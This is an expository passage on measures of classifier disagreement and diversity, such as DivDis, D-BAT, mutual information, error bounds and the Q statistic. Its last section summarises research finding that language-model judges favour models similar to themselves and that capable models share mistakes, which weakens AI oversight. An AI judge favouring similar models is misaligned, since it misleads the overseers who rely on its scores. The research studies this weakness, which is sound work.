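DICE can penalise two models for using the same imperfect shortcut, because they share its errors. If the shortcut predicts the label perfectly, the models share no information beyond the label, so two copies of the background classifier score as well as a background classifier and an animal classifier. Real features contain more detail, such as the shade of the grass, and DICE would discourage both models from keeping it. But they could both discard the shade and still classify every photograph by its background.

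## Which measure suits which use

People also compare classifiers to choose between them using a few labels, to flag unfamiliar inputs, to bound a model's error without labels, and to combine or check models. A measure that works for one of these uses can fail for another.

### Choosing a model with a few labels

Suppose someone can label a few inputs to decide which of two classifiers to keep. An input that both classify the same way doesn't help, because its true label affects both accuracies equally. The two accuracies therefore can't differ by more than the disagreement rate, d. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most five percentage points, so the choice has little effect on accuracy.

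If two classifiers disagree on every point in a task with two labels, exactly one of them is correct on each point, so their accuracies sum to 100%. If one is 10% accurate, the other is 90% accurate, but if one is 50% accurate, so is the other. In that case neither is a good choice, however many labelled points are used to choose between them.

Independent predictions give a different result. Suppose one classifier is perfect and the two true labels are equally common. An independent classifier predicts label 1 on the same share of points, s, whether the true label is 0 or 1. It is right on s of the points with label 1 and 1 − s of those with label 0, which averages to 50% for any s. The two classifiers therefore disagree on half of the points, so labelling one random point has an even chance of showing which classifier is perfect, and labelling five has a 97% chance. Labelling a single point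 is enough if the classifiers disagree on it.

DivDis uses disagreement to choose between its heads, with a method Lee and colleagues call active querying. For each unlabelled input, they add up the differences between the predictions of every pair of heads. They then label the inputs with the largest totals and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" compares DivDis with two other methods on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the shortcut fits every source label, using between 4 and 128 extra labels. One method adds labelled exceptions to the source data and trains in the ordinary way. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains the last layer of an ordinary model on a small set with equal numbers from every group. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. It also needed fewer labels than they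 did when the inputs to label were chosen at random. On MNIST-CIFAR, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random labelling worked with 32.

DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two heads it has already trained with the help of unlabelled data. The other two methods have to learn the right feature from the labels, and they didn't use the unlabelled data. The experiment shows the value of having a good candidate to choose, and one could select among D-BAT's models in the same way.

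Lee and colleagues also calculate how many random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in error between the best head and the second best. For two heads and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, a gap of 50 points requires 36 labels and a gap of 10 points requires 877. The number of heads matters much less, since 20 heads with a gap of 50 points require only 54 labels. The formula is cautious because it has to cover every possible pattern of errors, including ones much less favourable than the perfect classifier above.

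It doesn't cover active querying, where the labelled inputs are not a random sample. A head could be right on the few inputs where the heads differ most and worse on the rest. Random labelling also lets people collect the labels before training, because the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the heads.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble usually averages its models' probabilities, and an uncertain average can serve as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. If two models each give all their probability to one label, the average is 50/50 when they disagree on an input, but there is no warning when they agree. Two independent classifiers that each predict the two labels equally often would agree on half of the unfamiliar inputs and so miss them. D-BAT's goal of disagreement on every unfamiliar input suits this use better. The difference shrinks with more models, since four fully independent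 classifiers would all agree on only one input in eight.

Pagliardini and colleagues first tested this with pairs of small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. The test images were blends of the form

t × (image of a 1) + (1 − t) × (image of a 0),

with t between −1 and 2. Only t = 0 and t = 1 give real digits, so an ideal ensemble would be certain there and uncertain elsewhere. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits. D-BAT pairs, which had the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled data, were also uncertain far from it. All the ensembles were about 99% accurate on ordinary test digits. The uncertainty of the D-BAT pairs varied a lot between runs, which the researchers attribute to the fact that their training doesn't directly target these blends.

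Their larger test used ensembles of four networks. The source data were five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and D-BAT used the other five as unlabelled data. The unfamiliar test images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The researchers compared D-BAT with an ordinary ensemble and MC-Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and averages 20 predictions.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar classes | Probability of the predicted class on unfamiliar images |
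|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 92.0% | Often above 0.9 |
| MC-Dropout | 90.4% | Often above 0.9 |
| D-BAT | 91.2% | Mostly below 0.7 |

If all four networks were certain, the average could fall below 0.7 only when no more than two of them chose the same label. D-BAT therefore produced real disagreement on classes it had never seen, while losing less than one point of accuracy. However, only D-BAT was trained with extra images. The comparison also covers confidence only on unfamiliar images, but low confidence is a useful warning only if confidence stays high on familiar ones. The SED ensemble that gave five different labels to almost every ordinary image fails this requirement.

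### Mutual information at a single input

Active learning, in which a program chooses the inputs that people should label, uses another quantity called mutual information. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. It is the mutual information between an input's label and the choice of model:

MI at one input = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

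The first term is the uncertainty about the label when we don't know which model is right. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew. The table gives values for two models that are equally likely to be right.

| Probability of label 1, first model | Second model | Entropy of the average (bits) | MI at this input (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
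| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |

The entropy of the average prediction is the same in the last three rows, but the last row is the only one where a label would do much to show which model is right. Mutual information is high when the models confidently disagree, so active learning selects inputs that maximise it.

DivDis minimises a different mutual information, between two heads' predictions across many inputs, which is always zero for a single input. Lee and colleagues write that their diversity term "resembles" Houlsby's criterion, except that they train models to optimise it. The formulas are similar, but they reward different things. If two models are certain of every answer, Houlsby's criterion is 1 bit on inputs where they disagree and 0 where they agree, so its average over the unlabelled data equals the disagreement rate. D-BAT is therefore closer to Houlsby's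 criterion than DivDis is.

### Limiting a model's error without labels

An upper limit on a classifier's error requires the largest disagreement that the true labelling could plausibly have with it, as in D-BAT's derivation, and mutual information can't provide this. If two labels are equally common and the classifier predicts each half the time, 0.53 bits of mutual information between its predictions and the true labels could mean an error of either 10% or 90%. Training a critic to minimise mutual information would push it towards 50% disagreement with the classifier, although the true labelling might disagree much more often.

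Rosenfeld and Garg base their limit on the disagreement discrepancy, Δ, which is how much more often a classifier, h, disagrees with another labelling on new data than on source data. If the other labelling is the true one, Δ is simply how much h's error rises, so

error on new data = error on source data + Δ(h, truth).

Nobody can compute the last term without labels. They replace it with the discrepancy of a trained critic and assume that this is at least as large as the true one. The resulting limit, which should hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

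source error + Δ(h, critic) + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and new inputs in the samples.

For example, suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of new ones. The first two terms add up to 5% + (30% − 2%) = 33%. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the allowance for sampling adds 3.4 points, so the limit is about 36%. With only 68 new inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, the allowance grows to almost 19 points.

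The limit is only "almost" provable because it depends on an assumption about the critic. If the critic could be any function, it could fit the source data and disagree on all the new inputs that differ from them, and the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics, arguing that the network's features are usually good enough for a simple function to do well on new data. If every simple critic that agrees with the classifier on source data also mostly agrees with it elsewhere, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labelling. Training also has to find a critic whose disagreement is close to the maximum, so the consistency of the surrogate loss matters.

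The limit often fails after training that makes source and new data hard to tell apart, because such training also prevents any critic from having a large discrepancy Δ, even if the classifier's true error is high. If a critic did have a large discrepancy, one could tell the two kinds of input apart by guessing "new" whenever the classifier and the critic disagree. With equal numbers of each kind, this guess would be right on (1 + Δ)/2 of the inputs, or 64% in the example.

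Mishra and Liu give less weight to the critic's disagreement on new inputs that look like source data. They assume that where the two kinds of data overlap, the classifier makes no more errors on new inputs than on source inputs. For any given critic, their limit is no tighter in theory than the original, so the improvement comes from finding a critic that gives a less pessimistic limit. On 4,000 artificial data sets, the original critics began to disagree with the classifier on source data as the overlap grew, while the new ones kept agreeing.

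They compared both limits with four methods that only estimate accuracy. The table includes two of these, one based on the classifier's average confidence and one that counts how often its confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, and how often the prediction was safe, meaning it did not overstate accuracy. The last two columns are for classifiers trained to make source and new data hard to tell apart.

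| Method | Average gap (points) | Safe predictions | Average gap, hard to tell apart | Safe predictions, hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 9.9% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 | 28.6% | 8.3 | 20.0% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 15.3 | 98.9% | 8.8 | 75.0% |
| Mishra and Liu | 11.9 | 93.4% | 7.4 | 73.3% |

The confidence threshold is the most accurate on ordinary classifiers, but it overstates accuracy about 70% of the time. The newer limit is 3.4 points closer to the truth than the original on these classifiers, but it fails more often. The experiments set δ to 0.01, so the newer limit should fail at most 1% of the time, but it failed in 6.6% of cases. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap. Someone who needs a dependable limit would do better with the original, even though it is further from the truth.

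### Voting and checking

When several models vote, or one model checks another, the measure should capture how often they make errors on the same inputs. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten such measures. One of them, the Q statistic, uses the shares of labelled data that both classifiers get right (R), both get wrong (W), only the first gets right (F) and only the second gets right (S).

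Q = (RW − FS) / (RW + FS).

It is positive if the classifiers tend to be wrong together, zero if their errors are independent, and negative if they tend to be wrong on different inputs. The correlation between their errors has the same sign. Like the signed correlation between predictions, it distinguishes positive from negative dependence, which mutual information does not.

The table shows this for two equally common labels and classifiers that are all 80% accurate on each label.

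| Errors | d | MI between predictions (bits) | MI given the label (bits) | Q | Accuracy of a vote among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 80% |
| Independent | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 89.6% |
| Never together | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −1 | 100% |

The order is the same when the second classifier is used to check the first. It can catch an error only if it is right on that input, and it is right on none of the first classifier's errors in the first row, 80% in the second and all of them in the third.

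Lee and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that ensembles do best when their members' errors are independent, but errors that never coincide are better still. Pagliardini and colleagues mention an older result that agrees with this. It relates an ensemble's error to the covariance between its members, which is zero when their errors are independent and can be negative when their errors never coincide.

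Independent errors are also very different from the independent predictions that DivDis rewards. The rate at which two classifiers disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If their predictions are independent and evenly split between two classes, they disagree on half of the points, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%. If they always disagree, their average accuracy is exactly 50%. Their errors then never coincide, and Q reaches −1 as long as each is sometimes right, but a vote between them is always a tie, so a good committee needs accurate members as well as different errors.

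Despite the clear pattern in the table, Kuncheva and Whitaker found diversity measures of doubtful use for predicting how much real ensembles gain from combining their members. Real classifiers differ in accuracy, and the errors within each pair don't determine the pattern of errors among three or more.

Brown (2009), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Multiple Classifier Systems*, separates accuracy from diversity by asking how much the predictions together reveal about the label. For two classifiers with predictions X₁ and X₂ and a true label Y,

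I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Y).

The first two terms measure how much information each classifier's predictions give about the label. The third subtracts the information the two sets of predictions share, and the last adds back the information they share among inputs with the same label. In the table, each classifier alone provides 0.28 bits about the label. Together they provide 0.28 bits if their errors always coincide, 0.46 if the errors are independent, and 0.60 if they never coincide.

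The last term can't rank the pairs by itself, because it is zero for independent errors and positive in both other rows, including the one with the best vote. DICE penalises a similar quantity for models' features, which discourages shared errors but would also discourage errors that coincide less often than independent errors would.

### Similar mistakes in language models

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of shared errors to language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They want a measure that corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the models' probabilities. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has the form

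κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would have if their errors were independent. For questions with K options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1).

The second part is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

Raw agreement rises with accuracy even when the models' errors are independent. With four options and independent errors, two 60% accurate models agree on 41% of questions and two 95% accurate models agree on 90%. The κ that corrects for accuracy is zero for both pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, instead corrects for how often each model picks each label. This is less useful in a multiple-choice test, where the order of the options is usually arbitrary and so how often a model picks "B" means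 little.

Another alternative, error consistency, compares only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and are both wrong on the same 10% of them, their error consistency is 0.375 whichever wrong options they choose. Their κ is 0.42 if they always choose the same wrong option on those shared errors and 0.13 if they never do. κ is therefore more suitable for finding out whether one model would repeat another's mistakes.

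The full version of CAPA replaces the chosen answers with probabilities. Observed agreement becomes the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models would match, and accuracy becomes the average probability a model gives the correct option. Two copies of the same model can then look unrelated if the model is uncertain. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question, its observed and expected agreement with its own copy are both 0.52, so κ is zero.

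Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two were less similar. Across many models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Raw agreement could not have shown this trend, because more accurate models agree more often even when their mistakes are unrelated. These findings are correlations, and the models may have other things in common, such as training data.
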